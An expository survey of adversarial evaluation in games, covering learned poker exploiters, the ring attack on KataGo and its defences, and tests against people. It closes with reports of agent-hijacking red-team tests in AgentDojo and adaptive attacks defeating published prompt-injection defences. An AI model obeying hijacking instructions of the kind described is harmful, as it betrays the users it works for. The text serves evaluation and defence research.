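Timbers and colleagues fix the tested agent's strategy and train an exploiter against it. At each turn, the exploiter uses the agent's strategy to work out which hidden cards the agent is likely to hold, and samples from those possibilities. It then searches through many simulated continuations of the game, taking the agent's replies from the same strategy. A neural network guides the search toward promising moves and estimates the value of positions where the search stops. After each game, training adjusts the network to fit the outcome and the moves that the search rated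 best. Timbers and colleagues then compare the exploiter's winnings with those of an exact best response.

The exploiter can query the agent's probability of taking each action in any position, which is far more access than most real opponents would have. Timbers and colleagues note that an evaluator who sees only the agent's moves could estimate these probabilities by sampling moves repeatedly or by training a model to imitate the agent. The result would still be a valid lower bound, but probably a looser one.

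In Leduc poker, the exploiter found 98% of the exact figure against an agent that moves at random. Timbers and colleagues also tested it against less trivial agents, which they made by running CFR+, a standard equilibrium-finding method, for only ten rounds. In seven small games, it found between 95% and 99.9% of these agents' exact NashConv.

Limit hold'em allows a direct comparison with local best response. These figures are NashConv in milliblinds, with the share of the exact answer in brackets:

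| Tested player | Exact answer | Learned exploiter | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 (100%) | 1,500 (100%) |
| Always calls | 2,330 | 2,270 (97%) | 2,310 (99%) |
| Moves at random | 8,800 | 7,960 (90%) | 5,690 (65%) |

NashConv covers both seats, so these numbers need halving before comparison with match results. Half of 1,500 is 750, the familiar figure for always folding. Half of 2,330 is 1,165, close to the 1,163 that Johanson and colleagues calculated for always calling.

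Neither exploiter is better against every player. Local best response assumes that everyone will call to the end, which is exactly true of a player who always calls and badly wrong for one who moves at random. The learned exploiter doesn't make this assumption, so it does better against the random player but slightly worse against the always-call player. An evaluator who had calibrated the two only on the always-call player would have chosen local best response, which misses a third of the random player's weakness.

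Dividing an agent's winnings by the exact maximum that any player could win from the same opponent also makes results comparable across opponents with very different weaknesses. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) reports this ratio for an agent that tries to exploit weak poker players, both for opponents used in training and for others held out for testing.

Timbers and colleagues also tested their proposal to measure strength by how much training an exploiter needs. In Leduc poker, they compared a player that always folds with a CFR+ agent after seven rounds of training. Their exact exploitabilities were almost identical, at 1.00 and 1.01, but the exploiter took longer to learn to beat the CFR+ agent. The learning curve therefore shows a difference that the exploitability figures don't, but it also depends on the exploiter. A person might spot in a few hands a pattern that a network needs thousands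 of games to learn, or never notice one that the network finds quickly.

### Systems tuned to a model of the opponent

In all these tests, researchers used an emulator to exploit a finished system. Developers also use emulators to design systems, by modelling the opponent they expect and computing the best reply. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) measured how a system designed this way performs against other opponents.

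Researchers typically recorded five million hands for each of seven programs that play limit hold'em. From these records, they estimated how often each program chose each action in each kind of situation, then computed a best response to that model in a simplified form of the game. Each best response then played against its target, the other six programs, and a near-equilibrium program called CFR5.

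They also proposed a safer alternative, the *restricted Nash response*. It is the equilibrium strategy for an altered game in which the opponent must follow the model in a fraction *p* of hands and may play in any way in the rest. If *p* is 0, it is ordinary equilibrium play, and if *p* is 1, it is a best response to the model. For values in between, no strategy that is equally or less exploitable wins more against the model. For the experiment, they chose *p* so that each restricted response was exploitable by about 100 milliblinds per hand.

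| Target | Best response: win from target | Best response: average over all eight | Restricted response: win from target | Restricted response: average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1239 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |
| S2298 | 33 | 2 | 31 | 54 |

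The best responses did well against their targets but mostly poorly against other programs. The one built for A60 won 2,170 milliblinds per hand against A60 but lost an average of 472 to the other seven programs. The restricted version won almost three quarters less against A60 but won an average of about 7 against the others.

A60 is a very weak program, yet it beat all six of the best responses built for other targets. A strong exploiter of one system can therefore be a useless test of another, even one with larger weaknesses. Exploits did carry over between closely related programs. S1239 and S1399 came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. The best response to S1399 won 75 from S1239, while the one built for S1239 won 106, so even this small change in the opponent reduced the winnings by about 30%.

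Restricted responses did not always score higher than equilibrium play. CFR5, which is not designed to exploit opponents, averaged 56 against the same pool, and three of the seven restricted responses averaged less. Their advantage depends on meeting the modelled opponent, or one like it, often enough.

A second experiment used *held-out opponents*, which played no part in building the system. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling made two adaptive players, one using best responses and the other restricted responses. Each player switched between four counter-strategies according to how well they were doing. Against the four programs behind the counter-strategies, both players averaged more than CFR5, though the best-response player did so only because of its large win over A80. Against two independently developed programs from the 2006 competition, the restricted-response player still did better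 than CFR5, while the best-response player did poorly. An average over the training opponents would have hidden this difference. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses exact best responses for the same reason, since tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents.

Restricted responses also depend on the quality of the model. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) modelled a slightly over-aggressive program called Orange from a million recorded hands and computed responses with increasing values of *p*. As *p* rose, the responses won more from the model, but beyond a certain point they did markedly worse against Orange itself.

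Less data made this worse. With fewer than 100,000 recorded hands, raising *p* made the responses both more exploitable and less successful against Orange. The source of the data also mattered. A million hands of Orange playing against itself were useless, because Orange avoided many situations and the model assumed by default that it would call in them. The useful data came from games against Probe, a program that never folds and calls or raises at random, which pushed Orange into a much wider range of situations. Logs of real attackers are likely to resemble the self-play data, because they cover only the situations attackers chose to enter.

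Johanson and Bowling's remedy, the *data biased response*, sets a separate *p* for each situation according to the number of times *n* that the opponent appeared in it. One version uses

*p* = *P*ₘₐₓ × min(*n*/10, 1)

where *P*ₘₐₓ is the highest trust the designer is willing to place in the model. If the records contain no examples of a situation, *p* is zero and the method prepares for a worst-case opponent there. With three examples, it gives the model 30% of the maximum trust. These responses did not overfit, even with *P*ₘₐₓ set to 1, and they could use self-play data, though data from Probe remained better. With only 100 or 1,000 recorded hands, they gained very little over equilibrium play, but as long as *P*ₘₐₓ was below 1, they also became only slightly more exploitable.

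### Games too large to solve

In larger games, evaluators cannot compute the exact worst case and must rely on an exploiter calibrated elsewhere. The test of Slumbot by Timbers and colleagues shows how misleading the result can be. In no-limit poker, their learned exploiter had won at least 95% of the estimated maximum against three of four simple players, and 77% against the fourth. Against a reconstruction of Slumbot, it won 1,259 milliblinds per hand. Local best response had already won 4,020 against the original, using the same four kinds of action and a rule that it wait until the third round. The learned exploiter could also have waited, but it did not learn to. Unless the reconstruction was much stronger than the original, the learned exploiter won less than a third of what was available.

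The simple players were a poor guide because they behave the same way whatever happens in the game, so an exploiter has little to discover. Solvable games may also differ in kind from large ones, so an exploiter's record in a solvable game may be weak evidence of its chances in a large one. Rudolph and colleagues point out that success in a game like Leduc poker means learning a precise strategy for a handful of recurring situations. In a large game, a player has to cope with vast numbers of situations that it never saw in training.

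Calibration is also least informative for the strongest systems. Timbers and colleagues found that small absolute errors became large percentage errors as an agent's exploitability approached zero, so an exploiter that reliably finds 98% of a large weakness might miss most of a small one.

Researchers can reduce these problems by calibrating on smaller versions of the game. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026) does this for takeover auctions, checking a learned exploiter on auctions small enough for exact calculation before using it on a larger one. In the study, a result of 0.000 on the large auction means that any exploitability is too small for the exploiter to detect, and is not taken as proof of an equilibrium. This interpretation is reasonable only if the exploiter works about as well on the large auction as on the small ones.

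Using several exploiters also helps, since one may find a weakness that the others miss. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which studies systems of up to thousands of agents, builds three exploiters by different methods and reports the best result as a lower bound. Adding exploiters can only raise such a bound. Ruling out a larger loss would require an upper bound, which nobody has yet found for the large takeover auction.

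## Adversaries trained to beat game-playing systems

In large poker games, a learned exploiter can miss most of a weakness without anyone noticing. A very high win rate limits how much an adversary can have missed, because no opponent can win more than 100% of games. Go is far too large to calculate the worst case exactly, but an adversary that beats KataGo in 97% of games must be within about three percentage points of it for the settings in that test.

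### The attack on KataGo

The method comes from work on simulated robots, in which Gleave and colleagues (2020) trained adversaries to beat humanoid figures that had learned a two-player contest through self-play. As Tseng, McLean and colleagues point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), those figures performed below human level, so they may have been vulnerable only because they weren't very good. KataGo was a good test of that explanation because it plays Go at a superhuman level.

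Wang and colleagues froze KataGo, so that it could not learn from its defeats, and trained a much smaller network to beat it. They could run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but could not read its weights. The adversary began with random play and learned only from its own moves, because its purpose was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. Like the poker exploiter that Timbers and colleagues built, it searched ahead using its target's network to predict the replies. Its first opponents were early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it won more than a set share of games (50% at first, later 75%), it moved on to a stronger version or to one that searched further ahead.

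Training the first adversary took only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, when KataGo chose each move directly from its network's first assessment of the position. It won by getting KataGo to end the game too early under the scoring rules of computer Go. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

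They trained a second adversary against the protected version, and it found an unrelated weakness. KataGo misjudges large groups of its own stones that form a ring, and fails to save them from capture. This adversary took about 14% of KataGo's training compute by their estimate, or 10% by that of Tseng and colleagues, who put KataGo's own training cost higher. It also beat KataGo without the protective rule:

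| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at a little over 128 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search helped KataGo, although the difference between the last two rows could be chance, since each covers only 50 games. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost, it still chose a losing move after examining a billion positions.

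KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 99% for most of a typical lost game, and often did not fall until one move before it lost the ring.

Other strong Go programs have similar problems. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Timbers and colleagues in which a learned exploiter beat a copy of DeepMind's AlphaZero in 90% of games when the copy did not search and in 65% when it examined 800 positions per move.

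### A beginner-level player as a test

Tony Wang, a novice at Go, played two games against each adversary and won all four. *Human games*, the research team's page of game records, lists margins of more than 250 points against the first adversary and of 36.5 and 65.5 points against the second. The team also put the second adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level.

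An opponent's strength in ordinary play is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness as a test. An evaluator who chose test opponents by rating would have rejected this adversary, yet it exposed a weakness that, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited in the years professionals and enthusiasts had been playing KataGo.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the games against people. The adversary plans by predicting its opponent's replies, and when it played a person it predicted the moves that KataGo would make without search, so in effect it relied on a bad emulator of its human opponent.

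The accuracy of this inner model can matter a great deal. Against KataGo examining eight positions per move, the first adversary won 88% of games when it simulated that search and 15% when it assumed KataGo did none. A human novice differs from KataGo far more than KataGo with that much search differs from KataGo with none. The second adversary seems less sensitive, since it won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 positions per move while predicting its opponent's replies as if KataGo did no search. Its win rate fell to 72% at 10 million positions per move, and part of that fall may have come from its predictions becoming less accurate rather than from better judgement by KataGo.

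Wang and colleagues predict that a more accurate model of the human player would not have changed the results much, because the adversary transfers poorly even between different versions of KataGo. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

Wang's victories confirm that the adversary is a weak general player, but they don't show how badly Wang could do against an adversary trained to beat Wang. This one was trained to beat KataGo, over about a million games and with unrestricted access to KataGo's responses, and had no such preparation for Wang. The match therefore can't support a general claim that people are more robust than KataGo.

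There is better support for the narrower claim that Go programs make mistakes amateurs can avoid. Tseng and colleagues examined the positions in which the programs go wrong and report that an amateur can find a correct defence virtually every time. This evidence doesn't depend on how the adversary modelled its opponent.

### Whether the adversary is too artificial

Few real opponents can practise against a frozen copy of their target for a million games while consulting its network. That access is realistic for KataGo, though, because anyone can download the program and run it. It is harder to tell whether the attack works on systems that the attacker cannot study in this way.

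Without any further training, the second adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but an ordinary player of its rank would almost never win. The adversary was still predicting KataGo's moves, so it repeatedly mispredicted its opponents' replies.

People did much better with the same strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, playing without computer help, beat the strongest program then available on the public server in 14 of 15 games. Pelrine also beat that program after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would win practically every game. Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero. Other players have since used the strategy against several programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public.

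Access to KataGo's network was thus important for finding the weakness but not for using it. The adversary's transfer rates would have understated the danger, because Pelrine, unlike the adversary, could adapt the strategy to each new opponent.

The objection is stronger when it concerns expected outcomes. Before Wang and colleagues published their attack, anyone forecasting KataGo's results against its usual opponents could safely have ignored the weakness, since apparently nobody was exploiting it. Afterwards, any player could learn the strategy from published games. An adversarial evaluation can therefore change the mix of opponents that a claim about expected outcomes has to cover.

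### Defences against old and new adversaries

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions typical of the ring attack, a share that later rose to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues tested the resulting versions of KataGo and two defences of their own.

One defence trained KataGo and its adversary in turn over nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The other defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional design might explain why the program misjudges large rings.

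All three defences looked good against old adversaries. KataGo with the extra training positions never lost to the original adversary. The version from the arms race lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the adversaries it had trained against. The transformer, which had never trained against the original adversary, lost 2.5% of its games to it.

Newly trained adversaries gave very different results. The compute shares below include the cost of any earlier adversary that the new one started from:

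| Defended system | Positions examined per move | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute as a share of the system's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Extra positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Extra positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Extra positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Extra positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
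| Arms race, last adversary in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Arms race, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Arms race, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last compute figure is so high because the transformer had relatively little training, while its adversary was trained further from the original adversary, which had already taken a lot of compute to train. The extra training for the attack took about 410 days on a single graphics processor, compared with 563 days to train the transformer.

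An evaluator who had tested the defended systems only against the original adversary would have approved all of them. Most of the new adversaries exploited variations on the same ring weakness. These variations look similar to a person and are no harder to defend against. The defended programs had apparently learned to recognise particular examples but not the general pattern. The 91% result came from a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit.

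At 4,096 positions per move, the new adversaries' win rates rose even as defensive training continued, from 47% against the May 2023 version of KataGo to 65% and then 75% against the later ones. Each result comes from a different adversary, so the rise doesn't mean that KataGo was becoming easier to beat. But because new adversaries could still beat the later versions, a falling win rate for any one adversary is weak evidence that the underlying problem is going away.

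The defences had some effect, since none of these adversaries matched the original's 97% at 4,096 positions per move. The arms race also made KataGo harder to attack at high levels of search. The separately trained adversary in the table won 81% of games at 512 positions but only 4% at 4,096. However, the last adversary from the arms race won 59% at 4,096 against the same system. An evaluation that used only the separately trained adversary would therefore have made the system look almost safe at that level of search.

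Greater robustness also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. When both programs examined 4,096 positions per move, the KataGo from the arms race lost 66% of its games to the undefended KataGo it had started from, so a tournament between the two would have favoured the one with the worse known weakness.

The later paper *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes another change to the network, which alternates convolutional and transformer layers. This design cut the estimated probability of a successful ring attack from about 70% for a purely convolutional network to 24%. The estimate uses 24 games that Wang and colleagues supplied, so it measures resistance to an old adversary. All three earlier defences passed that kind of test. It is unclear how this design, or versions of KataGo released after May 2024, would fare against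 an adversary trained specifically to beat them.

### How the exploiter affects the verdict

The Go results suggest that search makes a system more robust as well as stronger. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, found a similar effect in the card game Legends of Code and Magic. The reigning champion program, ByteRL, plays without search. Rubin built a search agent that considers many possibilities for the opponent's hidden cards before it moves, and one version won 50.5% of games against ByteRL. Rubin then trained an exploiter against each program. The win rate settled at 90% against ByteRL, but only 62% and 69% against two settings of the search agent.

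Two programs that are almost even in direct play can therefore be as much as 28 points apart against an exploiter. The comparison is loose, because the searching agent used different settings in the matches and in the exploiter tests, and there was only one training run against each defence. The attack method also came from an earlier study, which developed it to beat ByteRL. A method designed to beat a searching opponent might have narrowed the gap.

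In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) tested the same agents with two exploiters and got different results. The agents were trained on a version of the board game Diplomacy that has no negotiation. Diplomacy has seven players, who move at the same time and depend on one another's support. The researchers measured exploitability by putting one exploiter in a game with six copies of the agent.

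On each turn, the exploiter samples a few sets of moves that the agent's copies might make, tries out many moves of its own against them, and picks the one that leads to the best estimated position. The "few-shot" exploiter takes its candidate moves from a model of human play and its position estimates from an independent training run. The best exploiter that Anthony and colleagues found also uses the tested agent's own candidate moves, along with its own position estimates. The table gives each exploiter's margin against three agents when it samples four sets of moves per turn:

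| Agent | Few-shot exploiter | Best exploiter found |
|---|---|---|
| IBR | 0.129 | 0.341 |
| FPPI-1 | 0.262 | 0.364 |
| FPPI-2 | 0.140 | 0.411 |

IBR learned by responding to its own latest version, while FPPI-1 and FPPI-2 learned, in different ways, by responding to a mixture of all their earlier versions. FPPI-1 is by far the easiest to exploit when measured with the few-shot exploiter, but FPPI-2 is the easiest when measured with the best exploiter. The reported error ranges for these two agents do not overlap on either measure, so the reversal is probably not due to chance. FPPI-2 was also the strongest of the three agents in direct play.

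The amount of sampling matters too. With only one sampled set of moves, the few-shot exploiter gained 0.008 against IBR, indistinguishable from zero, while the best exploiter gained 0.160. During training, the agents became harder for the few-shot exploiter to beat, but the best exploiter's gain hardly changed.

Anthony and colleagues introduced the few-shot measure because people had learned to exploit earlier Diplomacy programs within a few games, so it may be more informative about human opponents who have little time to study an agent. The best exploiter gives a better lower bound for a worst-case claim. Neither is a reliable measure of overall strength. As Anthony and colleagues note, agents could follow a fixed plan and unite against anyone who departed from it, which would make them hard to exploit without making them good at Diplomacy.

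The same question arises when only one kind of exploiter is available. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained an agent named Solly to play a reduced form of Liar's Poker, in which players bid on how often a digit appears across everyone's hidden hands. They froze Solly at various points in its training and trained exploiters against the frozen versions. In the three-player game, each exploiter played against two copies of Solly and had a million steps to learn. A player who won every round with a successful bid would gain 2 units per round. The exploiters gained about 1.0 against a barely trained Solly but only about 0.25 against later versions.

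Solly probably did become less exploitable, since an agent with almost no training is likely to make obvious mistakes. But the figures are lower bounds, as Dewey and colleagues say, so they don't establish how much it improved. The later versions may have weaknesses that take more than a million steps to find. A larger exploiter did no better, which suggests that network size was not the limit, but it used the same learning method and could have missed the same weaknesses.

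Solly also played roughly evenly against experienced human players, but KataGo's record shows that such results are weak evidence about the worst case. Training a second exploiter by a different method, with a larger budget, against both early and late versions of Solly would be more informative. If the second exploiter also gained less against the late versions, the case for real improvement would be much stronger. If its gains stayed level, as those of the strongest exploit did in Diplomacy, Solly would mainly have become harder for the first exploiter to beat.

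## Tests against people and unfamiliar opponents in games

Most real opponents, unlike a learned exploiter, have not trained against the system they meet. A claim about expected outcomes therefore depends on whether a system that does well against its training opponents also does well against people or separately trained agents, which success in self-play does not establish.

### Swapping opponents between training runs

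Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much agents depend on the particular opponents they trained with. They trained a pair of agents several times from scratch, changing only the random seed, and then matched every first player with every second player, including those from other runs. The resulting table of scores is a *joint policy correlation* matrix. Here is an invented example with three runs, where each entry is the two players' average combined score:

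| | Second player, run 1 | Second player, run 2 | Second player, run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player, run 1 | 30 | 18 | 22 |
| First player, run 2 | 20 | 31 | 19 |
| First player, run 3 | 24 | 17 | 29 |

Players who trained together are on the diagonal and average 30. The other six pairings average 20. The proportional loss from meeting an unfamiliar player is the difference between the two averages divided by the diagonal average:

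(30 − 20) / 30 = 33%

The real losses were as large or larger. In a game of laser tag, where agents score by hitting each other with a beam of light, the average fell from 30.44 to 20.03 on one small map, a loss of 34.2%. On a larger map, where agents could see less of what was going on, it fell from 20.15 to 5.71, a loss of 71.7%. The swapped players came from an identical training process, so they were about as familiar as a held-out opponent can be. (Each entry adds both players' scores, so a low one means fewer hits in total, not that one side beat the other.)

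In two games where the agents had little need to respond to each other, the loss was only 0.3% when they collected apples and 2.2% when they had to reach separate destinations. Training against a mixture of agents at several skill levels cut the laser-tag losses to 5.5% and 15.0%.

### Several equilibria in Diplomacy

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, found a similar problem in a much larger game. They trained an agent called DORA to play Diplomacy without negotiation, using no records of human games. In a two-player version, DORA scored 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck, even though the players could practise against it first. However, an agent trained to exploit DORA beat it more than 85% of the time.

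The seven-player game went differently. Bakhtin and colleagues placed one agent among six copies of another, so a score of 14.3%, or one seventh, would mean that the two were equally good. SearchBot is an earlier agent built from human games, and the "human-started" agent learned from human games before improving through self-play:

| Single agent | Six copies of | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
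| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA beat SearchBot decisively when most of the players were copies of DORA, but did slightly worse than average when most were copies of SearchBot. Two versions of DORA that differed only in their random seed also each did badly when playing among copies of the other.

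Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to the game having several equilibria. Two players who ally against a third must agree on which unit attacks and which supports it, and their orders must match exactly. Either arrangement works if both allies use it, and neither ally gains by switching alone. A player used to one arrangement wastes its moves among players used to the other. The guarantee that an equilibrium strategy gives in a two-player zero-sum game does not extend to seven players. Self-play settles on some conventions, but nothing steers it towards the ones people use. Starting from human games apparently steered training towards those conventions, at least well enough to beat SearchBot.

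SearchBot is itself an emulator, though, and no people took part in the seven-player tests. The format also favours whichever agent has six copies, because the copies share the same conventions, while seven strangers online may not. Some of DORA's skill did carry over. Against six copies of DipNet, a weaker agent trained on human games, DORA scored 22.8%, well above an equal share but less than half of the 49.4% SearchBot scored against them.

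### A learned model of human partners

The cooking game Overcooked allows a more direct test, because researchers could compare a learned model of people with real people. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified version of the game for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). In it, two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for every onion soup they deliver. The researchers recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchen layouts and kept 12 to 17 games for each layout. They split the recordings in two and trained an imitation model on each half. A new agent trained with one model and was tested with the other, which stood in for a person.

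They compared this agent with one trained by self-play and one trained in a small population of learning agents. Both scored very well with partners like themselves, but with the stand-in, both struggled to match even a plain imitation model. The agent trained with a human model did much better with the stand-in.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one of the three agents. The agent trained with a human model did best in three layouts and about as well as the better of the other agents in the remaining two. Its advantage was smaller than with the stand-in. They suggest that people learned the agents' habits during a game and adapted to them, for example by keeping out of their way, which the stand-in could not do. If so, the stand-in made the self-play agents look worse than they were. In a contest, a stand-in that never adapts would probably make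 a system look better than it is, because real opponents would learn its habits and exploit them.

The result also depends on which games count. The researchers removed 41 games in which people did nothing, left early or seemed more interested in testing the agent than in making soup. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). Excluding them makes sense for predicting how the agent does with willing partners, but an adversarial evaluation needs people who get in the agent's way to see what happens.

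Carroll and colleagues use a small example to explain why self-play agents have more trouble with cooperation than with competition. In a competitive game, the agent picks the move that guarantees it 3 points against the best reply, and it gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, it picks the move that earns the pair 8 points if its partner also plays perfectly, but they get only 1 if the partner makes a mistake. So an agent that overestimates the other player scores more than it expected in the competitive game and less in the cooperative one. Diplomacy has elements of both. The argument about competitive games assumes that the agent's guarantee is real, but KataGo's losses show that self-play does not always produce one.

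Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation for the Overcooked results in *OvercookedV2*. They added to self-play training the kinds of situation that an unknown partner might create, and concluded that most failures with new partners came from agents reaching unfamiliar situations, not from a deeper difficulty in coordinating. Carroll and colleagues had considered this explanation and thought it unlikely. Self-play scores predicted results with people poorly under either explanation, but if Gessler and colleagues are right, developers may need a wider range of training situations more than they need data about people. Gessler and colleagues consider the original game unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers, and designed a new version in which training on a wide range of situations isn't enough by itself.

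### Which training opponents help

A varied set of training partners can still leave out important behaviour. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an Overcooked agent trained with many partners, all of whom tried to maximise the score by making onion soup. When a partner wanted to make tomato soup, the agent added onions anyway, producing worthless mixtures.

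*Alpha-Kitten* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) measured what outside opponents add to self-play in the card game Exploding Kittens. Its agents trained in a league of fixed opponents and earlier versions of themselves. Two of the training recipes differed only in that one reserved at least 40% of games for the fixed opponents. Two language models that had played no part in training won 14.8% of games against agents from the ordinary recipe, but only 7.3% against agents trained with the reserved games. In a playoff among the 20 best trained agents, however, the agents trained with the reserved games did worse, finishing 17.7th on average, compared with 14th for those from the ordinary recipe.

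A developer who chose an agent by its results within the league would therefore have passed over the recipe that did best against opponents outside it. The evidence is limited because only three agents with the reserved games reached the playoff and Ananda Kumar ran each recipe with one seed. The language models were also weak players, and one won only half its games against an opponent that moved at random. The recipe with reserved games also did best against a rule-based program, but that program was among its training opponents, so this is weak evidence about how it does against unfamiliar ones.

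Self-play sometimes works better than training against fixed opponents. *MARSHAL* (2025) found that language models trained only against fixed expert opponents overfitted to them and did worse on games they had not trained on than models trained by self-play. A plausible reason this result differs from the Exploding Kittens result is that the Exploding Kittens agents faced about 30 fixed opponents and still played many games against themselves.

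### Open play by volunteers

In April 2019, OpenAI Five, a system that learned the team video game Dota 2 through self-play, beat the world champions 2–0. OpenAI (2019) then let anyone play against it for four days, saying it wanted to find out how far people could exploit it. The company already knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-on-one program.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against OpenAI Five, which won 99.4% of them. The total includes 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, which OpenAI counted as wins. Without them, the win rate is 99.0%.

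The 42 human wins were spread over 29 teams, but one team had 10 of them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). ONE Esports reported that the 10 wins were consecutive and that the team consistently used split-pushing, a known tactic in which players spread out to attack several parts of the map. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, so this team had probably found something that worked reliably and that self-play had not prepared the system for. A news report of one team's tactics can't show exactly what the weakness was, and the event ended before other teams had much time to copy the strategy.

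The 99% win rate is a good estimate of how OpenAI Five did against the teams who turned up that weekend, playing with 17 of the game's 117 characters. The ten wins are evidence about the worst case, but they barely affect an average over thousands of games. A later version that OpenAI trained from scratch beat this one in more than 98% of games, so the 99% win rate doesn't mean that the system was close to perfect.

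Like red-teaming, open play is better at finding weaknesses than at ruling them out. KataGo's ring weakness persisted through years of ordinary play. Volunteers decide how long to keep trying, and most have little reason to lose repeatedly in search of a flaw. More than two fifths of OpenAI Five's wins came against teams that gave up early.

When the volunteers in a test are the intended opponents, fidelity is no longer a problem, but the result still depends on which of them play. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, entered an agent in the public rankings of an online strategy game for two months without changing it. It won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games against 173 accounts. It won 88% against people rated below 80 and 70% against those rated 100 or more, so the overall rate depends on how strong the opponents were. One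 leading player, using several accounts, played 249 of the games (22%) and won only 26% of them. This is some evidence that the agent had no weakness a strong player would soon find, and it is stronger evidence than single games against hundreds of strangers would give, because this player had many chances to learn.

Some tests with people are too small to establish much. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), four people played five games each against a simulated wrestling agent and won two of the 20. Even if the games were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the human win rate would run from about 1% to 32%.

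A twenty-game match can be more informative if the opponent is an expert with time to prepare. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, tested a self-play agent for the board game Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, the game's most decorated player. They spread the games over three weeks, told Niemeijer the agent would not adapt, and paid him $1,000 for taking part plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. The agent won 15 games, drew four and lost one. It also won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship, who played in a wider range of styles but had less opportunity to study the agent.

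Because Niemeijer prepared for the match, it was a better search for weaknesses than most open play, but it was very short compared with the training of a learned exploiter.

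## Red-teaming experiments that vary the attacker

Nobody can calculate a best response to a modern language model, so evaluators can't measure how far an attack on one falls short of the worst case. But they can keep the model and its tasks the same, change the attacker, and measure how much the attack's success rate changes. If it changes a lot, the success rate reflects the attacker as much as the tested system.

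### New attacks, more attempts and different instructions

In hijacking tests that CAISI published in January 2025, new attacks raised the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81%. Anthropic had recently upgraded the model, and the new version resisted the old attacks much better than its predecessor. An evaluator who used only those attacks would have reported a clear gain in security, but the gain held only against attackers who reuse old methods.

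The tests took place in AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated settings in which an agent does office work, books travel, handles banking or uses a workplace chat service. The red-teamers developed their attacks for the office tasks, but they also worked in the other three settings. The model never changed, though, so the result applies to attackers who can practise on the model they will face. It also doesn't separate the effect of adapting to the model from that of the red-teamers' skill and effort.

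In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapted to them. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attackers beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

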